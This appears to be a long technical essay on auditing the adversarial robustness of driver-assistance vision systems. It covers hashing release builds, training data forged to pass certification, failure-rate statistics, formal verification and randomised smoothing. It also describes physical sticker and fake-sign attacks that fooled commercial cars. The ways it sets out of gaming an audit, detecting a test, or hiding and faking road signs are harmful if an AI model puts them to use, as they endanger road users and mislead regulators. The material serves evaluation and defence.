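Secure hardware is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. It runs the model in a protected part of the processor and signs the result. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite studies in which this took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as running the model normally. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the model or allow false results. For a camera system, a locked room with the weights in it seems simpler than either method. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when the auditor can't visit, or when someone needs to check the result again years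 later.

### Is the tested system the one on sale?

A company could give the auditor a hardened model and sell a different one. More often, the two will differ for innocent reasons, such as engineers retraining the detector a week after the audit or converting it to run on the car's computer.

The basic safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that almost certainly changes if anything in the file changes. Before the test, the provider should freeze the release build and give the auditor a signed hash of every file that can affect the result, including the weights, the image preprocessing software, the confidence thresholds, the camera calibration and the firmware. The auditor checks the hashes on the unit under test and can later buy a car from a dealer and check them again. If the provider hashed only the weights, the auditor would miss a change to the confidence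 threshold, and that change alone could determine whether the car brakes.

An auditor may not be able to calculate gradients for the converted model on the car's own computer. The auditor can instead run the white-box attack on the original model and test the release build on the resulting images. If the attack works much less often on the release build, the conversion may have made the model more robust, or the auditor may need to adapt the attack to it.

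A notified body's certificate must include the data needed to identify the system, though the European Commission's text of the annex doesn't mention hashes. Under the full procedure, the provider must also report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. But the provider is the first to judge whether a change matters, and it may not realise that retraining on a few thousand extra pictures has made the detector easier to attack.

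Hashes don't work when the model runs on someone else's servers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider can update such a model silently, and they list reliably confirming its version as an open problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest a statistical signature. The auditor could, for example, save the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs and repeat the queries after deployment. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but the model could have changed even if every answer matched. Adversarial examples that only just succeed may be especially useful inputs, because a small change to the model is more likely to alter the answer.

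Scaramuzza and colleagues' proofs apply to the committed model, so a dishonest company could keep producing valid proofs for it while running another. The researchers call this the "deployment integrity gap". They recommend combining the proofs with secure hardware that reports which model is running, or with signed records of every model the service loads.

Even identical software can behave differently in a test. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, cars ran software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. A car could in principle recognise an empty track with a soft dummy on it and brake more readily there. Comparing hashes would not reveal this, since the car on sale would run the same software. The auditor would have to read the source code, or compare the track results with tests that look like ordinary driving.

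### Passing an audit with forged data

A company can also cheat even when it uses the right model, an honest training process and valid proofs. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examines nine published schemes for certifying a model without revealing it. Six were at least partly vulnerable to forged training data. Of those six, three were vulnerable as designed. The papers describing the other three don't specify when the company sees the test data, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make those schemes vulnerable too.

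The paper's example is an insurer that wants to reject nearly all claims and still pass an accuracy audit. The insurer knows which past claims the auditor will use, so it builds its training data around them:

1. It includes every audit claim with the correct decision.
2. For every number in each claim, it adds two near-copies, one with the number slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, and labels both "reject".
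3. It trains an ordinary decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the result.

The tree memorises the audit claims and rejects almost everything else. In one of the attacks, the model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. Proofs that the company trained the model correctly and that it was more than 99% accurate on the audit data would both be valid. Comparing the averages of the training data and the audit data doesn't reveal the problem either, because the company can add extra copies of the audit claims until the averages match.

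Luck and colleagues tested the attack mainly on decision trees and tables of personal data, with only preliminary results for neural networks, and none of the nine schemes certifies resistance to adversarial examples. The same weakness could still easily affect an adversarial test. If a carmaker knows that the auditor will use a particular clothing pattern, or pictures from a public collection, it can train the detector on exactly those and leave it vulnerable to others. It may do so without meaning to cheat, since training on known attacks is a normal way to improve a model.

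The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws new test data and starts the test. An auditor who has the release build can establish this order by recording the build's hash and the date, without a zero-knowledge proof. For an adversarial test, the auditor should choose new pictures and optimise new patterns after the commitment. With SMIRK, that could mean generating pedestrians and movements that the developers have never seen.

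Luck and colleagues also calculate how much new data the auditor needs. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t, and the auditor passes any model whose measured error rate is at most t + δ. The chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ, or of failing one whose true rate is at or below t, is then no more than

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, the chance is below one in a thousand. With only 1,000 cases, δ has to be about 0.063 for the same confidence, so a detector with a limit of 5% could pass with a true error rate of nearly 18%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so 10,000 frames from a few drives would count for much less. It also covers only the kinds of scene and attack that the auditor sampled.

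The auditor can't safely reuse data once the company has seen it. This is another reason to keep the company from watching the tests. It also makes simulators valuable, since they can produce new scenes much more cheaply than a film crew.

The auditor should treat the provider's own test results with similar care. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to repeat a sample of the company's internal tests. The auditor should pick the sample, because the company could leave out embarrassing results. It also helps to ask for the raw outputs, the random seeds and the logs of abandoned runs. The auditor needs to know about all 40 attempts at a defence, even if the provider reports only the one that succeeded.

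## What does passing an adversarial test prove?

An auditor who has the weights, the release build and fresh test data may still find nothing that makes a system fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how the auditor searched. The auditor may have tried known attacks without success, used random trials to put an upper limit on the failure rate, or used a program to prove that a whole set of inputs contains no failure. Randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of each input and takes the most common answer, combines random trials with proof.

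| Evidence | Claim it supports | What has to be true | What it can handle in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | These attacks, with these settings, didn't work on these inputs | The attacks were strong and suited to the system | Anything, including a whole car |
| Random trials | Failures are rarer than a stated rate, with stated confidence | The trials are independent and resemble real use | Anything, but very low rates need billions of trials |
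| Exact proof | No input in a defined set causes the failure | The set covers the real threat, and the proof software has no bugs | Full answers for networks of a few hundred neurons, partial answers for much larger image networks |
| Randomised smoothing | No change below a calculated size alters the answer, with stated confidence | The product uses the same vote as the test | Models of any size, but only for small changes and at a high computing cost |

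### When the attacks don't work

PGD is sometimes a good guide to whether failures exist, but it can also be very misleading. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove or disprove statements about neural networks. On one set of image problems, a simple entrant that searched for failures with PGD found 33, as many as the winning program. On another set, where the designers had deliberately hidden failures that PGD would struggle to find, the simple entrant found none and the winner found 45. Few real products would contain failures hidden on purpose, but a defence that hides its gradients can make failures similarly hard for PGD to find.

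Adversarial attacks also don't give a failure rate, whether they fail or succeed. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of an aircraft's terrain warning. Suppose testers find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain that makes the warning sound too late. They have shown that the fault exists, but the certification authority also needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet. The testers need random trials to estimate that.

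### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 clean trials, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.001. To show that it is below one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion clean trials. SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake, has to process ten pictures a second, and at that rate the trials would take nine and a half years of continuous testing. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need another 1.7 billion trials.

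The 3/n rule is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this interval to certify control software that testers can't look inside. It rejects the more familiar normal approximation because it is unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. After 3,000 clean trials, the normal approximation gives a margin of error of zero, as if the system could never fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval still requires independent trials drawn from the same conditions.

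Another common choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how much a measured average is likely to differ from the true one. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes it as valid but loose for small error rates. After 3,000 trials without an error, it gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the error rate, while the exact method gives 0.1%.

Auditors can sometimes run fewer trials by first proving that some inputs are safe. Ray and Thakkar's toy example is a safety monitor that receives mostly small numbers and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.57% of its traffic. Their tool proves that the other 99.43% is safe and then samples only the remainder, where each trial is 176 times as informative. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. It works only on programs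 with whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic, which excludes camera networks.

A low failure rate also gives little protection against an attacker, who can deliberately send the toy monitor a number above 50. Like the linear stop-sign model, a system could meet a one-in-a-billion target for accidents and still fail under every attack.

### PROSAC: a statistical bound on one attack

An auditor can still use these statistics by choosing the pictures at random and attacking each one. *PROSAC* (Liu, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a pass-or-fail test. It defines a model's adversarial risk as the share of all inputs that the model gets right without the attack and wrong with it. A model that passes is "(α, ζ)-safe", where α is the highest acceptable adversarial risk and ζ is the highest acceptable chance of passing a model whose true risk is above α.

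The test works like this:

1. The auditor fixes the attack, the perturbation budget, α and ζ.
2. The auditor attacks n randomly chosen inputs that played no part in training, and records the share R that the attack breaks.
3. The auditor calculates a p-value, which is small if such a low R would be surprising in an unsafe model:

   p = min{ exp[−n · h(min(R, α), α)], e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉) }

Here Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n trials if the true failure rate is α, and h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].
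4. The auditor repeats this for the other settings an attacker could choose, such as the step size, and keeps the largest p-value.
5. The model passes if that p-value is no higher than ζ.

Liu and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. With these values, the formula passes a model if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 photographs. If the attack succeeds on none, the first term becomes (1 − α)ⁿ, which gives the 3/n rule again. To certify a risk below 0.001, an auditor would need about 3,000 photographs without one successful attack.

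Liu and colleagues use a search algorithm that picks promising settings, because trying every setting would take too long. The search only approximates the largest p-value, so a strict guarantee needs a threshold somewhat below ζ.

A pass applies only to the named attack and budget. The budgets here limit the total change to the picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, passed against a query-only attack called NES at a budget of 0.16 and failed at 0.17. Against the gradient-based AutoAttack, it had already failed at 0.026. A test using NES alone could therefore have led to the model being certified as safe at about six times the budget at which AutoAttack defeats it. The conference version of the paper, by Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), used four other attacks, and a pass there would be just as specific.

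PROSAC's definition of adversarial risk excludes inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, so a model that was always wrong would have a risk of zero and pass. An auditor should therefore report ordinary accuracy next to the PROSAC verdict. A risk limit of 10% may be fine for comparing research models, but it would be far too high for an emergency brake.

Liu and colleagues argue that the test suits the AI Act's requirement for thresholds defined in advance. The test has the right form, but the provider would still have to choose α.

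### RoMA: a bound on random disturbances

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, estimates how often a random disturbance makes a model fail. It needs only black-box access, as long as the model gives confidence scores. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, describe the steps:

1. Take one input and make many randomly disturbed copies, all within a set limit ε.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
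3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation, called Box–Cox, and test again.
4. From the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores, calculate the chance that a wrong answer's confidence exceeds a threshold c:

   P(failure) = 1 − Φ((c − m)/s)

   Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose 1,000 disturbed copies give an average wrong-answer confidence of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimates a failure rate of about 3 in 10 million. Counting failures among the same 1,000 copies could show only that the rate was below 3 in 1,000. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that confidence still follows a bell curve far beyond the observed data.

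That assumption can be badly wrong. If one disturbance in 10,000 hit a weak spot and caused an error, a sample of 1,000 copies would miss it about 90% of the time. The scores could still pass the normality test, and RoMA's estimate would be about 350 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sampling could miss a narrow weakness and lead to a false certificate.

RoMA has done well in comparisons that needed less precision. On small collision-avoidance networks, where another program could calculate the true failure rates exactly, its estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact program took hours. For a language model with random typing errors in its input, the scores often weren't normally distributed even after transformation, but two estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true values. These results suggest that RoMA is useful for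 failure rates of a few per cent. They can't validate it at one in a billion, because an error of even a hundredth of a percentage point would be 100,000 times the target rate.

gRoMA extends the method from one input to a category, such as "pedestrian". It draws random examples of the category, runs RoMA on each one the model classifies correctly, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tried it with 100 images per category on a classifier of small pictures. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. With only 100 images, the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, far more than the difference between a cat and an aeroplane.

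### A proposal for one failure in a billion hours

Levy and Perl want regulators to build certification around these tools. In the first stage of their April 2026 proposal, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances ε that the system must handle. In the second stage, the developer runs RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test using the same δ and ε.

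Their case study is an emergency brake with a δ of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, a figure borrowed from aviation. They split this allowance among three causes of failure (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor), each weighted by how often it occurs:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

The sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. The glare and scratches have lower weights, but the paper doesn't give numbers for them. If the lens were scratched for one hour in a thousand, for example, a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ under that condition would use up 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the allowance.

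The case study shows how a certificate would be structured, but it reports no measured failure rate, so it doesn't show that any brake could qualify for one. The units also differ, because the target is per hour while RoMA estimates the chance of failure per disturbed picture, and a camera may take 36,000 pictures an hour. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often a pedestrian is in the way and how many consecutive bad pictures would stop the car from braking.

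The sample size is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate it in advance for a δ of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence. The result is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take roughly 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is conservative, but here its conservatism makes the proposed test impossible. An exact binomial calculation would require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is at least conceivable in a simulator.

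RoMA's main limitation is that it measures robustness only to random perturbations. Levy and Perl state that it does not cover malicious attacks, although they sometimes call the failures it counts "adversarial". The image network that Zhang and colleagues tested, which coped well with random noise but not with attacks, could have earned a respectable score. The exposure weights have the same limitation. Glare may be rare on an ordinary drive, but someone with a bright lamp can create it as a pedestrian crosses.

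Levy and Perl suggest that the certificate could serve as evidence under Article 15 of the AI Act. It would be relevant to the article's duty on accidental errors but would hardly help with its separate duty on deliberate manipulation.

### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification calculates what a network can do over an entire set of inputs instead of sampling from them, so a correct proof holds for that set however clever the attacker is.

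Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is a + b, and the auditor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2, and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem by the sign of x. If x is zero or negative, a is zero, and if x is positive, b is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so it never exceeds 1.5.

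Real verifiers use much tighter bounds than this, but they also split whenever the bounds are too loose. Each split can double the work, and a network with 300 neurons of this kind has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations.

The classic test case for proving safety properties of neural networks is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible turn instructions. A typical safety property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every combination of inputs in that region, not just small changes around a few examples.

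Some of these proofs originally took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, three programs settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding real violations of the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them. A proof still covers only the network's advice, not whether the pilot will follow it or whether the sensors are reporting the right positions.

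Levy and Perl put the practical limit of formal methods at a few thousand neurons, but tools in the competition have passed that limit. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed a change to only one pixel. Factors other than size also make verification difficult. The competition's vision transformers had only about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties for changes of one brightness step per pixel.

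Two of the benchmarks are closer to road safety. One uses a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than those from a road camera. α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 cases that the network would still detect the object after any permitted change. The other uses traffic-sign classifiers with heavily simplified weights. There, α,β-CROWN found failures in 36 of 45 cases, proved none safe and left nine undecided.

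Networks are easier to verify if developers train them for it, but this training lowers their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, one such network was right on 83.5% of unaltered pictures, and a verifier could prove it right on 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For the common limit of 8/255, a second network was right on 57.2% of unaltered pictures and provably right on 35.5%. The best classifier in Bunzel's review was right 75.3% of the time under attacks of about that size. Some of the gap between 75.3% and 35.5% may be failures that the attacks missed, but much of it probably comes from the accuracy that developers give up to make a proof possible.

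Verifiers also have bugs. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 programs returned at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. Another program reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody found a counterexample, so the extra proofs may be right, but it returned ten bad results on other problems. Rounding is also a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and a car's computer rounds every number. An auditor should run at least two independent verifiers and then test the release build.

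Good verifiers are at least becoming easier to make. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months, mostly by directing the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second in the competition with no recorded errors. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Exact methods need the model's weights, so an auditor who can only query the model can't use them. The inputs a proof covers also have to match the threat. A proof for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't show that the model will detect a pedestrian in a patterned jacket.

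### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with almost any model. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability p, no change of total size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and R is the certified radius. The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much between them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bounds hold whatever the model's architecture.

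Nobody can measure p exactly, so the auditor uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on it. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16.

A total change of 1.16 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so spreading the change evenly alters each by 0.003, less than one step on the 256-step brightness scale. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a total of about 12. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 gives a total of 43, so the certificate wouldn't cover anything like a sticker.

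More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains that developers usually have to train the model on noisy pictures, which lowers its accuracy on clean ones. The method is therefore less convenient in practice than in theory for an auditor with a finished product.

Adding more copies increases the radius only slowly. If all 200 copies agree, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 1.83σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 3.81σ, about twice as large for 500 times as many copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs, with up to 100,000 copies of each, took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per photograph. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the original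 model, so a car would have to take a vote on every picture while driving, although it could use fewer copies than the auditor.

Researchers have extended the method to models that combine pictures and language, as in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Running it on a large model doesn't guarantee a useful result. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied it to a language model with 8 billion parameters that looks for attacks on computer networks. With noise adapted to the traffic data, the model gave correct, certified answers for 76% of cases in one dataset at a radius of 0.05, but for 4% in another.

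Both exact proofs and smoothing can certify a wrong answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of answer, whether or not the current answer is right. If a system already reads a stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", it could certify that slightly altered pictures of the sign read the same way. A classifier that gave the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every input. Researchers in a laboratory can exclude wrong answers because they know the right ones, but a car on the road doesn't. Cullen and colleagues worry that customers will hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections. They also recommend keeping certificates away from outsiders, because an attacker can use the certified distance to decide where to search.

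### Who should set the pass mark?

Under the AI Act, providers set their own thresholds. Levy and Perl argue that a public authority should set them after open debate, because they determine how much risk other people have to accept. They compare a threshold to a speed limit, which reflects a judgement about how many accidents are tolerable in exchange for getting around. Their argument is convincing because a developer has an interest in choosing a threshold that its product already meets, and pedestrians have no say in the choice.

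However, regulators may lack the knowledge to choose a good threshold, and one borrowed from another industry can be impossible to verify, as the braking example shows. A pass mark should therefore come with a confidence level and a test method that can reach that level.

A failure rate is a reasonable pass mark for accidents, but attacks have no natural rate because the number of failures depends on how many people try. For attacks, it makes more sense for the regulator to specify what an attacker may do and what must not happen. For an emergency brake, the rule might be that the car stops in at least 99% of runs in which the pedestrian wears a pattern optimised with full knowledge of the model's weights. About 300 independent runs without a failure would support that claim with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of pattern tested. This many runs is feasible in a simulator, and possible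 but expensive on a track.

A single robustness score can't be compared across threat models, though it would be simpler for buyers. Cullen and colleagues show that a guarantee about one kind of change shrinks or disappears when the attacker uses another. For an input of d numbers, a certified radius of R for the total change guarantees safety only up to R/√d per number when the attacker can change every number at once. With 150,528 numbers, that divides the radius by 388. Neither radius covers rotating the picture, which can change a great many pixels without making the object harder for a person to recognise.

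Even on similar sets of tiny photographs, one network might score 99.5% with gRoMA, another 75.3% under strong attack and a third 35.5% by formal proof. A buyer who didn't know what the scores meant would probably choose the first network, although its score is no evidence that it can withstand an attack.

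## Do laboratory attacks predict failures in real systems?

Laboratory attacks can show that a failure is possible, but their success rates don't reliably predict how often the same attacks work on finished products. When researchers tried three published attacks on four commercial cars, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Other products have been much easier to fool. Part of the difference comes from the attacker's goal, because hiding a real sign from a car at all times is harder than making the car detect a fake one once.

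### Stickered signs and four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether stickers could hide road signs from cars that anyone can buy. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at NDSS, a leading security conference, in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars and agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars. The four are among five models they list: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

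The team chose three attacks that had already transferred from one research model to another in physical tests. RP2, from 2018, adapts the sticker method introduced by Eykholt and colleagues to object detectors. The other two, SIB and FTE, date from 2019 and 2022. None of the original code was public, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Their versions of RP2 and FTE had almost the same success rates as the originals, and their version of SIB did better.

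Nobody outside the manufacturers could see the cars' models, so these were transfer attacks. The team computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitutes, and stuck the patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They ran all 30 combinations of three attacks, two substitute models and five functions three times each. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the cars to recognise even a clean one. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the clean signs in every run.

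Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The attacks' success didn't even follow the order of the transfer rates reported in the original papers. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

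The 6.67% is an average over cars, and no single car behaved like the average. Four of the five functions resisted every pattern, while a third of the patterns defeated the fifth every time. An auditor examining one product shouldn't use the average to estimate that product's risk.

Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues report that the overall 6.67% is statistically significant, but they couldn't calculate significance for single combinations because the three results were always identical. They explain that testing each car took more than two hours, and that 30 runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely.

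The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because the figure counts every car sold by the five candidate brands. The team tested one model each from four of them, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

The study also leaves out some attacks that an auditor would want to try. On the cars, the team tested only attacks that hide a sign, not ones that fake a sign or turn one sign into another. The results are also little evidence of what an attacker could do by buying the car, extracting the model and computing a pattern for it directly.

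### A car needs to notice a sign only once

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs is one major reason the attacks did so badly. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds.

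Memory makes sense as ordinary engineering, since a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign just before the car reaches it. It also changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose the car has m separate chances to notice a sign as it approaches. If an attack hides a real sign with probability hᵢ at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

P(sign stays hidden) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

To fake a sign, the attacker needs only one success. If the car accepts the fake with probability aᵢ at moment i, then

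P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. An attack that fakes a sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of the time. A table of average success per frame would rank the first attack higher, even though it is less likely to succeed overall.

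Wang and colleagues calculate the number of moments as m = d/(vt), where d is the distance from which the car can recognise the sign, v is its speed and t is the shortest time it needs to memorise the sign. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, that gives about two moments if the car needs a full second and about 45 if it needs only one frame from a camera running at 20 frames a second. They don't know the true value of t, because one second was the shortest display they tried, so they averaged over 20 values of t and three common speeds.

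They then printed the three attacks again, measured them outdoors against research models and calculated how often each would hide a stop sign for the whole approach:

| Attack | White-box: average per frame | White-box: whole approach | Transfer: average per frame | Transfer: whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

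The white-box figures are for the detectors attacked in the original papers, while the transfer figures are averages over six other models, which is why RP2 can score higher on transfer than in the white-box test. An attack can also fail because it works poorly at one range of distances. In the white-box test, RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would almost certainly have detected it.

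SIB has a hiding version and a faking version. With white-box access, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking when judged frame by frame. Over the vehicle's whole approach, however, faking has the higher estimated success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. When the attacks are transferred to other models, the estimates are 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding.

These estimates treat the moments as independent, although real failures come in runs, as in the SMIRK example. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the hiding attack in the ten-moment example would work 90% of the time instead of 35%, and the faking attack 10% instead of 65%. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, so faking likely has an advantage, but a smaller one than the formula suggests.

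The formula also gives a reason to doubt the car-park test. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but just over two seconds at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it has about a 24% chance of hiding it for the whole approach at 5 mph and a 79% chance at 30 mph. The team chose 5 mph for safety, but the slow approach may have made the cars look more resistant to attack than they would be on a road.

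Memory can't be the whole explanation for the 28 failures. The one function that the attacks fooled belonged to a car with memory, while the only car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns. Those patterns may not have suited that car's model, but this is hard to tell from outside because the display shows only whether the car eventually detected the sign. An attack that hid the sign in 95% of frames could look the same as one that did nothing. An auditor with access to the detector's output should record every frame, since an attack that nearly worked may need only a slightly better pattern to succeed.

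Memory affects defences too. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against hiding has to work only once, while a defence against faking has to work at every moment. Adding memory to cope with blocked views therefore gives some protection against hidden signs, but a fake sign that fools the camera briefly will also stay in memory.

### Fake signs, and umbrellas that attract drones

A later test found that faking signs works well on commercial cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector classifies as a road sign but most people don't. Some look like street art or an advertisement. The team designed the pictures using a public detector, without access to the cars' models. They then drove two cars from leading brands past the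 pictures, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the car away after each run to clear its memory. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning when no such sign was there.

In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought one of these pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise was less convincing as everyday scenery.

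This fits the prediction that faking is easier than hiding, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the attack, the cars and the signs all differed from those in the car-park study. The 97% also describes only what appeared on a screen. Ma and colleagues used a simulator to test whether a car would act on a fake sign, and the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, but early enough for the car to react. The simulated car never stopped for the older fakes they tried, including SIB's, which the detector noticed only at short range.

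In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported what they described as the first successful attack on a production car's sign recognition. They worked for Harman, a car-electronics supplier, and altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different number. They expected few of the altered signs to transfer to the car, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from different angles and tested the photographs on a second classifier. About 100 candidates fooled that classifier from more than 90% of the positions where it read the clean sign correctly. The team picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

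That 40% isn't comparable with 6.67%. Morgulis and colleagues reported only on signs that had survived the screening, and had guessed before the experiment that fewer than 5% would transfer. They also counted an attack as a failure if the car showed nothing, which the car-park study would have counted as a success. But they counted it as a success when a sign froze the recognition system for about a minute, as some unexpectedly did. The screening is still realistic in that a patient attacker would discard the patterns that didn't work.

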